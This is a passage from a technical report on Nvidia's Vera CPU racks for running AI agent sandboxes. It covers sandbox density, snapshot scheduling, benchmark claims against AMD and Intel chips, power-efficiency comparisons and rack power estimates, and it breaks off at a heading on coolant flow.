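The services ran on different amounts of hardware, so the table doesn't rank their software, but it does show how much delay slow starts can cause. Starting 75 sandboxes a second is enough to keep the rack full, but filling it from empty at that rate takes five minutes, as long as each sandbox in the example runs. If a training run has to wait for a fresh set of sandboxes before each round, its GPUs may be idle for much of that time.

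### Two thousand sandboxes on one CPU

Daytona has also tested Vera. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026) reports that Vera brought 1,000 sandboxes online in 10.8 seconds, while an x86 system needed 88.4 seconds. With 2,000 sandboxes running at once, Vera completed 12.7 jobs per second. The test appears to have used a single chip, because the web address of Daytona's own post ends in "when-2000-agents-share-one-cpu".

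That is about 23 times the 88 sandboxes per CPU behind the rack's advertised figure. Across 256 CPUs, it would come to 512,000 per rack. The result is good evidence that one sandbox per core is not a technical maximum, but it doesn't show that a rack could usefully run half a million agents.

As a rough check, the published rate of 12.7 jobs per second means that 88 cores can give each job at most 6.9 seconds of one core's time. If all 2,000 sandboxes had a job in progress throughout, the average job took 157 seconds and used a core for at most 4.4% of that time. For the rest, the sandbox was idle or waiting for a core. Only the waiting would bother users, and these figures don't show how much of it there was. To find out, a buyer would need the delay for each job and a comparison with fewer sandboxes.

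Memory would also limit who could repeat the test. With the rack's recommended memory, 2,000 sandboxes on one CPU would have about 390 MB each, less than half the median peak memory use that Chang and colleagues found.

Vera's lead in the start-up test was about eightfold, but the other customers whose agent tests Coutand lists reported speedups of only 1.5 to 2.2 times. Something other than core speed, such as storage or memory, may have limited the x86 system, whose chip Coutand does not name. Vera's rate of 93 starts a second on one CPU would be more than enough for the whole rack in the five-minute example, provided that the scheduler, the network and the store of sandbox files could keep up.

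### Pausing idle agents

The memory limit is calculated as if each sandbox stays in memory for its whole life. Scheduling software can let the rack serve more sandboxes by saving an idle sandbox's memory and files as a snapshot, giving its place to another sandbox, and restoring it when the agent needs it again. The agent then continues where it left off, with its programs still running and its files in place.

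Agent Substrate is an open-source system that does this on Kubernetes. Royal and Hockin introduced it at Google in May 2026. Nvidia's *Agent Substrate* (2026) announced in November that the project had moved to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, and that Nvidia engineers were contributing to it.

Kubernetes on its own is too slow to do this. It runs programs in units called pods. To create one, it records the pod in a central database, chooses a server, fetches the software and sets up the network. This takes seconds, which is acceptable for a web service that runs for weeks but far too long for an agent running a 10-millisecond command. Operators can avoid the delay by keeping a pod running for every agent, but most of those pods will be idle most of the time.

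Agent Substrate keeps a fixed pool of pods, called workers, running. Agents and their environments, called actors, take turns on these workers. When a request arrives for a sleeping actor, the system restores the actor's snapshot onto any free worker without creating a new Kubernetes pod. CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that Kubernetes tracks only the worker pools and actor templates, not the much larger number of agents.

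Deciding when to pause an agent is hard because it may need to resume a moment later. Dynamo, Nvidia's software for serving models, can give Agent Substrate an estimate of how long the model will take to start replying. Agent Substrate can then keep an actor in memory during a short wait, or suspend it during a long one and restore it just before the reply is complete.

Pausing raises only the memory limit. If each sandbox in the third workload were in memory for only a quarter of its lifetime, that limit would rise from 100,000 to 400,000 sandboxes. The cores would still allow only about 157,700, because pausing doesn't reduce the agents' work. Pausing doesn't help with training sandboxes that are always active, because they have no idle time.

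Nvidia advertises ten times the density of standard containers. With one sandbox per core as the baseline and 70% utilization, that requires agents to be active at most 7% of the time. In an Agent Substrate demonstration, about 250 actors share eight pods, or about 31 per pod. By the same calculation, those actors could be active only about 2% of the time. The demonstration uses small request-counting web servers, which are much lighter than coding agents. According to the project's documentation, the software is in early development and not ready for production.

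Snapshots also create traffic. Suppose 100,000 agents with 2 GB of memory each were suspended and restored once a minute. If every snapshot were a full copy, the rack would have to write and read 6.7 TB per second in total, or about 52 GB per second for each of 128 servers. In the example configuration that CNCF published, snapshots go to cloud storage, so all of this traffic would cross the network. Suspending each agent once every ten minutes would cut the load to about 5 GB per second per server, which is still considerable. Snapshotting is therefore much better suited to agents that wait for people than to agents that wait a few seconds for a model.

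Vera is an Arm processor, and CNCF's configuration includes an Arm version of the software that isolates the actors. But a snapshot of a running program contains instructions and processor state for one instruction set, so an actor suspended on an x86 server can't resume on Vera. Operators with mixed hardware therefore need a separate pool for each type of processor.

### Scheduling without a central database

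Modal rebuilt its system to remove a different bottleneck, in how it assigned sandboxes to servers. The old software queued every new sandbox and recorded it in a central database, then wrote to the database again when it chose a server. Weld and Adams say Kubernetes has a similar problem. In the worst case, the work of placing pods grows with the number of servers multiplied by the number of pods, and every server must also report regularly to the central store to show that it is still running.

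In the new system, each server keeps track of its own sandboxes and regularly publishes its free capacity, so no central record has to be correct before a sandbox can start. Many scheduling servers read these reports and keep a copy in memory. To start a sandbox, one of them picks a server that seems to have room and contacts it directly. The server accepts if it has room and otherwise refuses. The reports may be slightly out of date, but a wrong guess only leads to a refusal. Modal can add scheduling servers as demand grows. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) covered the redesign in September. Modal has opened the new system to customers as a beta.

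How much of this applies to Vera racks depends on how many there are. Modal's million sandboxes needed tens of thousands of servers, or at most about 100 sandboxes per server. One Vera rack has perhaps 128 servers, so an ordinary scheduler should be able to track them. But each server would hold more sandboxes than Modal's did, with 176 at the advertised density and about 780 in the third workload.

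Crowded servers also caused trouble for Modal. The new schedulers sent sandboxes to servers so quickly that many had to wait for the same lock in the Linux kernel, which lets only one program at a time change network settings. Some sandboxes took tens of seconds to start, so Modal had to change how it sets up networking. The median start now takes less than half a second, but Weld and Adams still attribute much of the delay in the slowest starts to contention among sandboxes starting on the same server. A buyer of dense servers should test for this contention before worrying about the scheduler.

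### How overload shows

Tail latency, the delay on the slowest requests, usually rises before the average does, so the average may look healthy when a rack is already too full. ComputeSDK, which compares sandbox providers, asked one of them to start more than 100,000 sandboxes simultaneously. The median request took 586 milliseconds, but 5% took longer than 1.97 seconds and 1% took longer than 2.69 seconds, more than four times the median.

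A server that is short of CPU time slows every program a little, but one that runs out of memory usually has to kill a program, and the agent may lose its work. In reinforcement learning, the damage can be harder to notice, because the training software may score the killed attempt as the model's failure and then train the model on an error that the hardware caused.

A full system may also fail to start new sandboxes. A web service with no free worker might return an error by default, but Agent Substrate can park the request, holding it until a worker is free. The agent then experiences a delay instead of a visible error, so operators who use parking should record how long requests wait.

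Tests often miss failures that occur when many sandboxes run at the same time. *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* (Snelling, 2026) describes how ComputeSDK, the company Snelling founded, revised its test to catch them. The original test created sandboxes and removed them immediately, so it measured how quickly a provider could start them but not how many it could keep alive together. The revised test keeps all the sandboxes alive until the run reaches its peak, then checks each one again. It separately counts those that started properly but died before the check, which the earlier test would have counted as successes.

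Snelling also found that a single machine sending all the requests reached its own limits before the provider did. ComputeSDK settled on about 100 sandboxes per test machine. At that ratio, generating the load for a full Vera rack of 22,500 sandboxes would take 225 small machines. A buyer could reasonably ask Supermicro to run such a test before delivery, with the memory specified in the order and the buyer's own agents in the sandboxes. A test with empty sandboxes would prove little, since they need hardly any CPU time.

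### How many CPU racks to place beside the GPU racks

Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia gives a ratio of CPU racks to NVL72 racks. The best available guide is the Vera Rubin POD, which has 16 NVL72 racks and 24 racks of four other types. Nvidia does not say how many of each type there are, but its bandwidth figures narrow the range. Nvidia lists 10 PB/s in total for the fast links inside racks, of which the NVL72 racks supply about 4.2 PB/s. Supplying the rest would take about nine Groq 3 LPX racks, which speed up text generation and which Tom's Hardware reports provide 640 TB/s each. That leaves about 15 racks for CPUs, storage and networking together. The POD could therefore have anywhere from one CPU rack to about 13, or from 20 to 250 sandbox cores per GPU, which is too wide a range to plan with.

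Other reference designs seem to leave out the CPU rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies a unit of 1,152 GPUs with 864 TB of CPU memory. An NVL72 rack has 54 TB, according to Wccftech, so the unit's 16 racks account for all of it. Nvidia lists a 100-megawatt AI factory with 40,000 GPUs and up to 30 PB of CPU memory, which also matches the NVL72 racks alone, although rounding could hide one or two CPU racks.

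Nvidia also says that every AI factory requires "millions of CPU cores". A million cores would fill 44 CPU racks, but the NVL72 racks in the 100-megawatt factory already contain about 1.8 million. Those cores manage the GPUs, and Nvidia doesn't say whether its figure includes them.

An operator can work out a ratio from its own agents instead:

Cores needed = (agents the GPUs serve at once / model's share of task time) × average cores per agent / target utilization

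The part in parentheses is the number of agents with a task in progress, including those whose tools are running while the GPUs serve others. Suppose one NVL72 generates text for 10,000 agents at once. Choi and colleagues found that local tools took 39% of a coding task's time, which leaves roughly 61% for the model, so about 16,400 agents would have a task in progress. At 0.22 cores each and 70% utilization, they would need about 5,200 cores, or 23% of a CPU rack, so one CPU rack would serve about four NVL72 racks.

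With retrieval agents, the same NVL72 would keep about 32,300 cores busy, or 1.4 CPU racks, because the model took only about 38% of their time and each used 0.86 cores on average. The figure of 10,000 agents is an assumption, and the number of cores is proportional to it. Cores on the test machine also differ from Vera's. But the sixfold gap between the two workloads would remain whatever the number of agents, so no single ratio in a reference design could suit both.

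Operators can decide how many CPU racks to add after measuring their first agents, as long as they reserve room and capacity in the data center. This works because the CPU rack takes the same kind of power and cooling connections as the NVL72.

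## Judging how fast the Vera processor is

The capacity estimates above count cores, but cores differ in speed. A core that is twice as fast finishes a sandbox's jobs in half the time, or can serve about twice as many sandboxes that are mostly idle. Outside testers agree that Vera's cores are fast, but published figures for Vera's lead over x86 cores range from about 6% to 100% or more, largely because testers chose different x86 chips and programs.

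### Inside the Olympus core

Vera's core, Olympus, is the first that Nvidia has designed for data centers. A core fetches a program's instructions, decodes them and carries them out, several at a time. Its speed depends on its clock frequency and on the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle (IPC). Nvidia concentrated on IPC, arguing that a high frequency alone does not help agents' code, which branches too irregularly and waits for memory too often.

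Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle. *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), a University of Bristol comparison of four server chips, gives eight operations per cycle for AMD's Zen 5 core and six for Intel's Redwood Cove. The units differ slightly, because one instruction can become several operations, but Olympus is clearly a wide core.

A wide core needs a steady supply of instructions, which branches interrupt. At a branch, the program continues in one of two places, depending on a result that may not be ready yet. The core guesses which path to take, works ahead, and discards that work if the guess was wrong. Compilers and Python interpreters, which do much of the work in a coding sandbox, branch constantly. Olympus makes these guesses with what Nvidia calls a neural branch predictor, and it can follow two jumps per cycle.

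That name makes the predictor sound newer than it is. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, published on the chip-analysis site Chips and Cheese, Cozma and Lam (2026) point out that AMD sold a chip with this kind of predictor in 2012 and later added a different method that cut wrong predictions by 30%. They find Olympus's value prediction more unusual. When an instruction is waiting for slow data, the core predicts the value so that dependent instructions can proceed.

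Olympus also has several prefetchers, circuits that load data before the program uses it. One handles structures in which each item contains the address of the next, such as graphs. Intel has sold chips with a similar but more limited prefetcher since at least 2022, according to Cozma and Lam.

### One die and high memory bandwidth

All of Vera's cores are on one die, or piece of silicon, and share its level 3 cache. The AMD and Intel chips in the Bristol study divide their cores among several dies, and communication between dies takes extra time. Moore and colleagues measured how long one core takes to see data that another has just written. The slowest pair of cores on Vera took 77 nanoseconds. On the AMD chip, cores in the same group of eight took about 27, the fastest result, but cores in different groups took 130 to 244. The Intel chip took 45 to 61 within a die and about 14 more for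 each step to another die.

The single die probably matters less for sandboxes than Nvidia suggests, because separate sandboxes exchange little data. A sandbox with eight cores or fewer could fit inside one AMD group, where cores communicate faster than on Vera. Large builds and databases that spread across dozens of cores benefit more from a single die. Tests by Redpanda, a data-streaming company, show the same pattern. ServeTheHome reports that Vera moved less data between cores than its rivals when few cores took part, but far more when 64 did.

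Vera's memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type familiar from phones and laptops, here on eight replaceable modules. It makes 9,600 million transfers per second (MT/s) on each of 32 channels, and each transfer carries 32 bits, or 4 bytes. The peak bandwidth is therefore:

9,600 MT/s × 4 bytes × 32 channels = 1,228,800 MB/s = 1,228.8 GB/s

Real programs never quite reach peak memory bandwidth. Moore and colleagues measured 1,088.2 GB/s on Vera using STREAM, a standard bandwidth test. That is 88.6% of the peak, close to the "over 90%" that Nvidia advertises. The Intel chip sustained 552.6 GB/s and the AMD chip 332.1 GB/s.

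Nvidia also claims more than three times the memory bandwidth per core of traditional data center CPUs. The Bristol measurements work out to 12.4 GB/s per core for Vera, 5.8 for Intel and 3.5 for AMD. Vera's bandwidth per core is therefore about 3.5 times that of the AMD chip, as claimed, but only 2.1 times that of the Intel chip. Both x86 chips were versions that Amazon rents out, and Intel sells others with more memory channels.

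Twelve busy cores on Vera reached 725.5 GB/s, two thirds of what all 88 achieved together. A few sandboxes can therefore use most of the chip's bandwidth during a burst, which helps them but may slow others. The benefit may be small for a typical agent task, because memory speed mattered little in the desktop study by Adiletta and colleagues. Vera's bandwidth is more likely to help when many memory-heavy sandboxes run at once.

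### Spatial multithreading

Nvidia calls Vera's way of running two threads per core spatial multithreading. Cozma and Lam argue that it is a form of simultaneous multithreading (SMT), not an alternative to it.

With Intel's Hyper-Threading, both threads on a core send work to the same execution units, so one can use capacity that the other leaves free. Vera's Olympus core instead gives each thread its own half of nearly everything except the caches. This makes speed more predictable because the threads don't compete for execution units, but a thread can't use the other's spare units. It gets the whole core only when the other thread goes idle.

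Nvidia suggests running a sandbox's main program on one thread and background tasks, such as logging and networking, on the other. Since the core divides its resources between the threads when both are active, the background tasks will slow the main program while they run. This may still slow the program less than interrupting it to run them.

Moore and colleagues measured the ratio of Vera's total output with two threads per core to its output with one. Half that ratio is roughly the speed of each thread relative to a thread that has a core to itself.

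| Program | Total output with two threads per core, relative to one | Approximate speed of each thread |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, a particle simulation that mostly waits for memory | 1.91 | 96% |
| EP, a set of independent calculations | 1.39 | 70% |
| Scientific applications, average | 1.11 | 56% |
| FT, a Fourier transform with a large input | 0.61 | 31% |

FT slowed down because two threads competed for the same cache and accessed main memory far more often. Dividing its data into smaller blocks turned the slowdown into a 13% gain. The same cache contention could also affect two sandboxes that share a core, even though each has its own execution units.

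None of these programs is an agent's tool, so an operator still has to find out which setting suits its sandboxes. According to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, AMD says ordinary SMT raises a core's total output by 30% to 50% on the Python code that agents write, because such code stalls often and the second thread can use the free capacity. If Vera gained 40% on the same code, each of two sandboxes on a core would run at about 70% of full speed. In cases like FT, two sandboxes sharing a core would produce less in total than one sandbox using the whole core.

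### Nvidia's claims and their baselines

Nvidia's headline figure for Vera has changed several times since March, and so has the comparison behind it.

| Date | Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Up to 1.5 times the sandbox performance | x86 processors |
| By July 2026 | More than 1.8 times the sandbox performance with all cores busy | "The latest x86 CPU" |
| July 2026 | 1.8 times the speed on selected SPEC programs | A 128-core AMD EPYC "Turin" |
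| November 2026 | 1.6 times as many agents per watt | The fastest x86 CPU, unnamed |
| November 2026 | Twice the agent speed | The most energy-efficient x86 CPU, unnamed |

*NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* (Burke, 2026) identifies the Turin baseline. Nvidia has also advertised "2X performance" for the Olympus core without giving a baseline. HotHardware asked for one and was told it was today's x86 server processors (*NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*).

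Nvidia hasn't shown both results on the same test, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.8 isn't evidence that the chip became faster. Nvidia also uses the higher figure to support further claims. In its example, a baseline CPU completes 45% of a training run's evaluations in the time available, and Vera completes up to 85%. But 1.8 times 45% is 81%, and even that assumes the evaluations spend all their time on computation that speeds up with the core.

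The SPEC results are easier to check. SPEC CPU 2026 is a widely used set of standard programs, and its "rate" version runs many copies at once to load the whole machine. Nvidia compared a server with two Vera chips to one with two EPYC 9755 chips, AMD's 128-core Turin model. As ServeTheHome reports in *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*, Vera scored 925 on the integer programs and the EPYC server 898, a lead of only 3%. The Vera server has 176 cores and the EPYC server 256, so the scores per core are:

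- Vera: 925 / 176 = 5.26
- EPYC 9755: 898 / 256 = 3.51

Each Vera core therefore did 1.5 times as much work on average, although the two servers did nearly the same amount in total. If the 1.8 is also per core, as Nvidia's wording suggests, a whole Vera chip is about 1.24 times as fast as a whole EPYC 9755 on the selected programs (1.8 × 88 / 128). The per-core figure better indicates how long one agent waits, while the total is more useful to a buyer who pays for whole servers and wants the most completed tasks.

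ServeTheHome also objects to comparing Vera with the EPYC 9755. AMD built that chip for balanced performance, with a top frequency of 4.1 GHz, and sells faster models with fewer cores to customers who care about speed per core. The 64-core EPYC 9575F reaches 5 GHz. In ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework*, the 9575F's official scores work out to about 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, which cuts Vera's lead to between 6% and 10%.

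The compiler accounts for part of the change. Nvidia compiled the programs with GCC on both machines, while AMD's official results use AMD's own compiler. Nvidia's score for the EPYC 9755 differs from the official one by about 16%, and some official results for servers with two such chips exceed 1,000, above Vera's 925. Both methods are defensible, since agents in coding sandboxes mostly compile with GCC today, but an operator running a database for years could well use the best compiler for each chip.

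### The criticism of the white paper

Nvidia published the SPEC scores in July in a 45-page white paper on Vera. Cozma and Lam accept that the chip is fast, and say early independent results are strong enough to rule out the idea that Nvidia's charts are "all fantasy". But they say the paper doesn't prove Nvidia's explanation of why Vera beats x86.

Their first example is Nvidia's diagram of multithreading, which shows the two threads of an x86 core taking turns at every stage. In real x86 cores, the early stages usually switch between threads from one cycle to the next, but the execution and memory stages can work on instructions from both threads in the same cycle. The diagram therefore makes ordinary SMT look more wasteful than it is.

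They make a similar objection about memory layout. Server chips can present their memory to software as several regions, some closer to a given core than others. The white paper shows an x86 server with 32 such regions as though that number were fixed, but operators can change it. The AMD machine that Moore and colleagues used had a single region per chip.

Nvidia's evidence about agents in particular is also open to objection. Nvidia relabeled four SPEC programs as "agentic benchmarks", treated undefined ratios from the chips' internal counters as proof of cause, and showed a 1.8x speedup for reinforcement learning in an unlabeled pictogram. The SPEC programs are relevant, since agents do compile code and run Python. But the programs don't start sandboxes, write to disk or wait for a network, all of which took up much of the time in the agent studies described earlier.

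### Tests by outsiders

Michael Larabel of Phoronix, a site that specializes in Linux benchmarks, published the first outside test in May. On average across all his benchmarks, Vera was 10% faster than the EPYC 9575F, 1.55 times as fast as Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and 1.63 times as fast as Grace, Nvidia's previous server CPU. According to Tom's Hardware, the benchmarks covered code compilation, Python, Java, file compression, video encoding and databases, among other tasks.

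The conditions favored Nvidia. Cozma and Lam note that Nvidia decided which kinds of workload Larabel could run and did not let him record power or frequency, and that he had one day with a pre-production machine. Nvidia says the selection centered on the agentic workloads Vera was designed for. That makes the programs more relevant to a buyer of this rack, but nobody knows how Vera would have done on the ones left out. Vera's narrow lead over the 9575F is the most useful result, because that chip is AMD's closest equivalent in the Turin generation.

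In October, Phoronix tested a server with two Vera chips on scientific software, including fluid dynamics and weather models. The competing servers had two EPYC 9575F, two EPYC 9755 or two Xeon 6980P chips, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026). TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reports that Vera did best in programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth.

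In the more detailed Bristol study, Moore and colleagues used the same compiler on all four chips and ran everything from small memory tests to six scientific applications. Nvidia lent them an air-cooled engineering sample of Vera, and they limited its power to the equivalent of a 450-watt TDP. On the applications, Vera was on average 1.89 times as fast as Grace and the 96-core Intel chip was 1.72 times as fast, so Vera was about 10% faster than the Intel chip on average.

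Results on individual programs varied widely around that average. Vera was 2.2 times as fast as Grace on OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics program limited mainly by memory bandwidth. But the Intel chip was 1.65 times as fast as Vera on GROMACS, which simulates molecules, and the AMD chip was 2.38 times as fast on miniBUDE, a small program that fits drug molecules to proteins. The last two programs depend on vector instructions, which apply the same arithmetic to several numbers at once. Vera's handle 128 bits at a time, compared with 512 for AMD's, so Vera needed almost four times as many instructions per core for the same work.

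Coding and search agents mostly run software that makes little use of vectors. An agent that does numerical analysis in its sandbox may use vectors heavily, so an operator with many such agents should test those agents separately. Moore and colleagues expect Vera's performance on some of these programs to improve as developers tune their libraries for it.

Tom's Hardware's October test is the broadest published so far, covering SPEC, Python, databases, compression, compilation and encoding. The site found that Vera led its Python charts and had more memory bandwidth than any competitor. It concluded that Nvidia's claims had substance, but noted that no standard benchmark yet measures the CPU's role throughout an agent's task.

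### Tests by companies that run agents

The sandbox companies' tests are closer to the rack's intended use. Coutand says that in Modal's comparison with a similar Intel machine, Vera completed up to twice as many sandbox jobs per core, with the largest gains under heavy load. Against a 128-core chip, that would be at most about 1.4 times as many jobs per chip.

A plausible reason for the gap to grow with load is that an x86 chip's cores can run at a higher frequency when only a few are busy, because each can use more of the power budget. When all are busy, the frequency falls and the cores compete for memory. Vera's lead would therefore be largest in a rack that an operator keeps almost fully loaded, and might be much smaller in one that is half idle.

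Modal's test did not cover live agents, as EconoTimes pointed out. Agents' sandboxes are often idle, so a live service may rarely load its cores as heavily as Modal did, and the test can't show how much sooner a user would get an answer.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, reported that coding tasks ran 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on "traditional CPUs". The speedup probably applies only to the time spent in the sandbox, so the whole task would shorten by much less.

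DeepInfra, which rents out access to AI models, reported that Vera ran the orchestration part of its own agent workload at up to 2.2 times the speed of the best x86 processor. Vera was the fastest of the four processor architectures it tested. Results from two database companies are relevant to using the rack without GPUs. ClickHouse's standard program, running on Vera without any tuning for it, took first place in the hardware ranking of the company's ClickBench test. DuckLabs measured Vera at about 1.5 times the median speed of an Intel Xeon 6 on a set of standard database queries.

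These companies ran their own software, so their results are more informative than another SPEC score. But Nvidia chose which results to publicize, and companies that saw no gain had little reason to publish. The results are good evidence that some sandbox workloads run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Vera as on the x86 machines those companies used, but weaker evidence about an average workload.

### Idle and loaded memory latency

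Nvidia and the Bristol researchers seem to contradict each other on memory latency, the time a core waits for data from main memory. Nvidia claims that Vera's peak memory latency is 40% lower than that of x86 CPUs, but Moore and colleagues found that Vera had the highest main-memory latency of the four chips they compared.

Bristol and Nvidia measured different kinds of latency. The Bristol test measures idle latency, the delay when the memory is otherwise quiet. It follows a chain of addresses in which each item gives the location of the next, so the core can make only one request at a time. In a separate post, Nvidia describes its figure as "peak loaded latency", the delay when many cores request data at once and the requests have to queue.

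A chip whose memory is slow to respond but has high bandwidth can do worse on the first test but better on the second. Suppose the programs on a chip together request 440 GB of data per second. That is about 80% of what the Intel chip in the Bristol study could sustain, but only 40% of what Vera could. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This expression equals 4 at 80% and 0.67 at 40%, so requests would queue about six times as long on the Intel chip. Real memory systems are more complicated, but their queues also grow steeply near their limits.

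Both findings can therefore be correct, though nobody outside Nvidia appears to have checked the loaded figure. To treat Vera and Grace alike, the Bristol researchers set both to manage memory in blocks of 2 MB, while the recommended large block for Vera is 512 MB. Smaller blocks require a chip to look up more addresses, which may have added to Vera's delay. Vera had the lowest latency of the four for data sets up to 128 MB, but this result may be too favorable, because the test repeats the same path through memory and one of Vera's prefetchers can memorize such a path.

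The loaded figure is more relevant to sandboxes on a server full of memory-heavy jobs. The idle figure matters more for an agent searching a large index on a lightly loaded machine, because the index won't fit in the cache and each step may depend on the previous one.

### AMD's Venice and Intel's next chips

Most of these comparisons use x86 chips from 2024. AMD has since launched Venice, whose largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores and a TDP of 600 watts. AMD and Nvidia have each published comparisons of Venice with Vera, and they disagree about which chip has the faster cores.

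AMD claims that Venice has up to 1.2 times Vera's performance per core and 2.2 times its total throughput, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores*. The throughput figure is unsurprising because, as Tom's Hardware observes, a chip with nearly three times the cores and a power limit 150 watts higher should do far more work in total. The per-core figure is harder to judge because AMD sells Venice in many versions, and those with the most cores are not the fastest per core. The 96-core EPYC 9686F, for example, reaches 5 GHz and needs 500 watts, according to XPU.pub.

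Nvidia claims that Vera has up to 1.5 times the performance per core of AMD's Venice on four SPEC programs. It did not test a Venice chip. It took an overall SPEC score of 2,070 for Venice and estimated the scores on individual programs by assuming that Venice has the same relative strengths and weaknesses it had measured on Turin. If AMD improved performance on some kinds of code more than others, the estimates are wrong.

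The overall score is more reliable. Venice's 2,070 is 2.2 times Vera's 925, which matches AMD's throughput claim and suggests a server with two of the 256-core chips. If so, Venice scores 4.04 points per core against Vera's 5.26, so with every core busy, a Vera core does about 1.3 times as much work as a core in the largest Venice.

An earlier AMD comparison deserves less weight. In AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*, a rack of 192-core Turin chips has 2.37 times the performance of a Vera rack on services such as web serving, caching and databases, and a Venice rack has 3.3 times. But AMD had no Vera results for these programs, so it multiplied its Grace results by 1.63, the average speedup Phoronix had found on a different set of programs. This gives only a reasonable guess at Vera's speed.

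No independent tests seem to have compared Vera with Venice yet, or with Diamond Rapids, the successor to Intel's Granite Rapids. Moore and colleagues list Venice and Diamond Rapids as subjects for future work. Buyers who can wait for such tests have good reason to, especially since AMD plans to ship more Venice models in the first half of 2027.

### Performance per watt

Nvidia's November claim of 1.6 times as many agents per watt comes from its own comparison of 100-megawatt data centers. Coutand doesn't name either x86 chip or describe the agents. The November claims give Vera 1.6 times the efficiency of the *fastest* x86 chip and twice the speed of the *most efficient* one. Chips built for speed usually sacrifice efficiency, so the fastest chip is fairly easy to beat on efficiency. An operator with a fixed power supply needs to know how Vera's efficiency compares with that of the most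 efficient chip, but Nvidia gives only the phrase "leading energy efficiency".

AMD claims the reverse, that Venice runs up to 2.8 times as many agents per watt as Vera. Neither company's figure is much use without its definition of an agent. Phoronix could not measure power in May, and the Bristol researchers limited their sample's power but did not publish its energy use.

Dividing the SPEC scores by the chips' TDPs gives a rough idea. This assumes that each Vera ran at its maximum of 450 watts.

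| Server with two chips | SPEC integer score | Total TDP | Points per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 925 | 900 W | 1.03 |
| EPYC 9755, Nvidia's measurement | 898 | 1,000 W | 0.90 |
| EPYC 9755, official results | about 1,000 | 1,000 W | 1.00 |
| EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 2,070 | 1,200 W | 1.73 |

By this measure, Vera is 3% to 14% more efficient than the older AMD chip, and Venice is about 1.7 times as efficient as Vera. TDP normally leaves out memory, where Vera has an advantage. Nvidia says Vera's memory typically uses less than 30 watts, against well over 100 for the DDR5 memory in most servers, although Cozma and Lam cite about 50 watts from the white paper. If memory used 50 watts for each Vera and 200 for each Venice, Venice would still be about 1.4 times as efficient on this benchmark.

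SPEC measures total throughput, so this calculation doesn't refute a claim about agents that each need a fast core. If an operator needs every tool call to finish within a set time, a slower core may miss that limit however little power it uses. But if agents can wait a little longer, many slower cores may be cheaper.

Vera's efficiency will also vary with its TDP setting, since lowering the setting usually reduces power by a larger proportion than speed. Supermicro hasn't said which setting its rack uses. If the setting is below 450 watts, the Bristol results may overstate the speed of the rack's chips.

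### A buyer's own test

A buyer can answer most of these questions by running its own agents on a Vera server and on one or two x86 servers. The test doesn't need a full rack, but it should meet the following conditions.

- Use the same software on every machine, including the sandbox software, and replay recorded model replies so that the agents issue the same commands. Then repeat the test with the best compiler and libraries for each chip. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* that Nvidia expects gains of up to 39% from tuning software for Vera, so a tuned Vera program against an untuned x86 one would prove little.
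- Choose rivals that a buyer might really purchase. One should have fast cores, such as the EPYC 9575F or its Venice successor, and another should have as many cores as possible.
- Keep all the cores busy, with as many sandboxes as the operator plans to run in production and the same mixture of jobs. Test Vera with one thread per core and with two. A second run at half load will show whether the advantage depends on a full machine.
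- Measure the power of the whole server, including memory, fans and network cards, with Vera at the TDP setting that Supermicro will use in the rack. Completed tasks per kilowatt-hour is a more useful result than any score divided by a TDP.
- Record tail latency as well as the average, for instance the time within which 95% and 99% of tool calls finish. Raise the load until that time exceeds what users or the training run can accept, and compare the machines by how many tasks each completes at that point.

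## Powering and cooling the rack

The TDP setting that limits Vera's speed also determines most of the heat the building must remove. After the March launch, ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed the rack's power requirements and predicted that the rack would be "a hot item". Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro appears to have published a figure since. A buyer can still make a fair estimate because the processors account for most of the rack's power.

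### Estimating the heat

At 250 to 450 watts each, the rack's 256 CPUs draw 64 to 115 kW in total. Almost all the electricity the rack uses turns into heat.

Memory probably draws power on top of this. In the white paper, whose text appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, Nvidia calls the 250 to 450 watts "processor TDP" and separately lists about 30 to 40 watts for a full set of memory modules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* gives the same range. The memory figures in the previous section differ slightly, but even the highest, 50 watts per CPU, would add only 13 kW to the rack.

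The table adds the other main loads. The 150 watts for each of the rack's 64 network slots and the 5% for power conversion are assumptions, because neither company gives these figures.

| Source of heat | CPUs at 250 W | CPUs at 450 W |
|---|---|---|
| 256 CPUs | 64.0 kW | 115.2 kW |
| Memory, at 30 or 40 W per CPU | 7.7 kW | 10.2 kW |
| 64 network cards at 150 W | 9.6 kW | 9.6 kW |
| Conversion losses of 5% | 4.1 kW | 6.8 kW |
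| Total | 85 kW | 142 kW |

This leaves out disk drives, Ethernet switches and management hardware. It also assumes that every component reaches its limit at once, which rarely happens in a live service with many idle sandboxes. But a training run that starts thousands of attempts together could come close, so the power and cooling systems have to cover the maximum. Until Supermicro supplies a measured figure, 142 kW is safer than 115 kW for planning a rack at the highest setting.

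An operator with less capacity can lower the TDP setting. If a site can supply and cool only 100 kW per rack, each CPU would get about 295 watts under the same assumptions and run more slowly than at 450 watts.

### How much coolant has to flow

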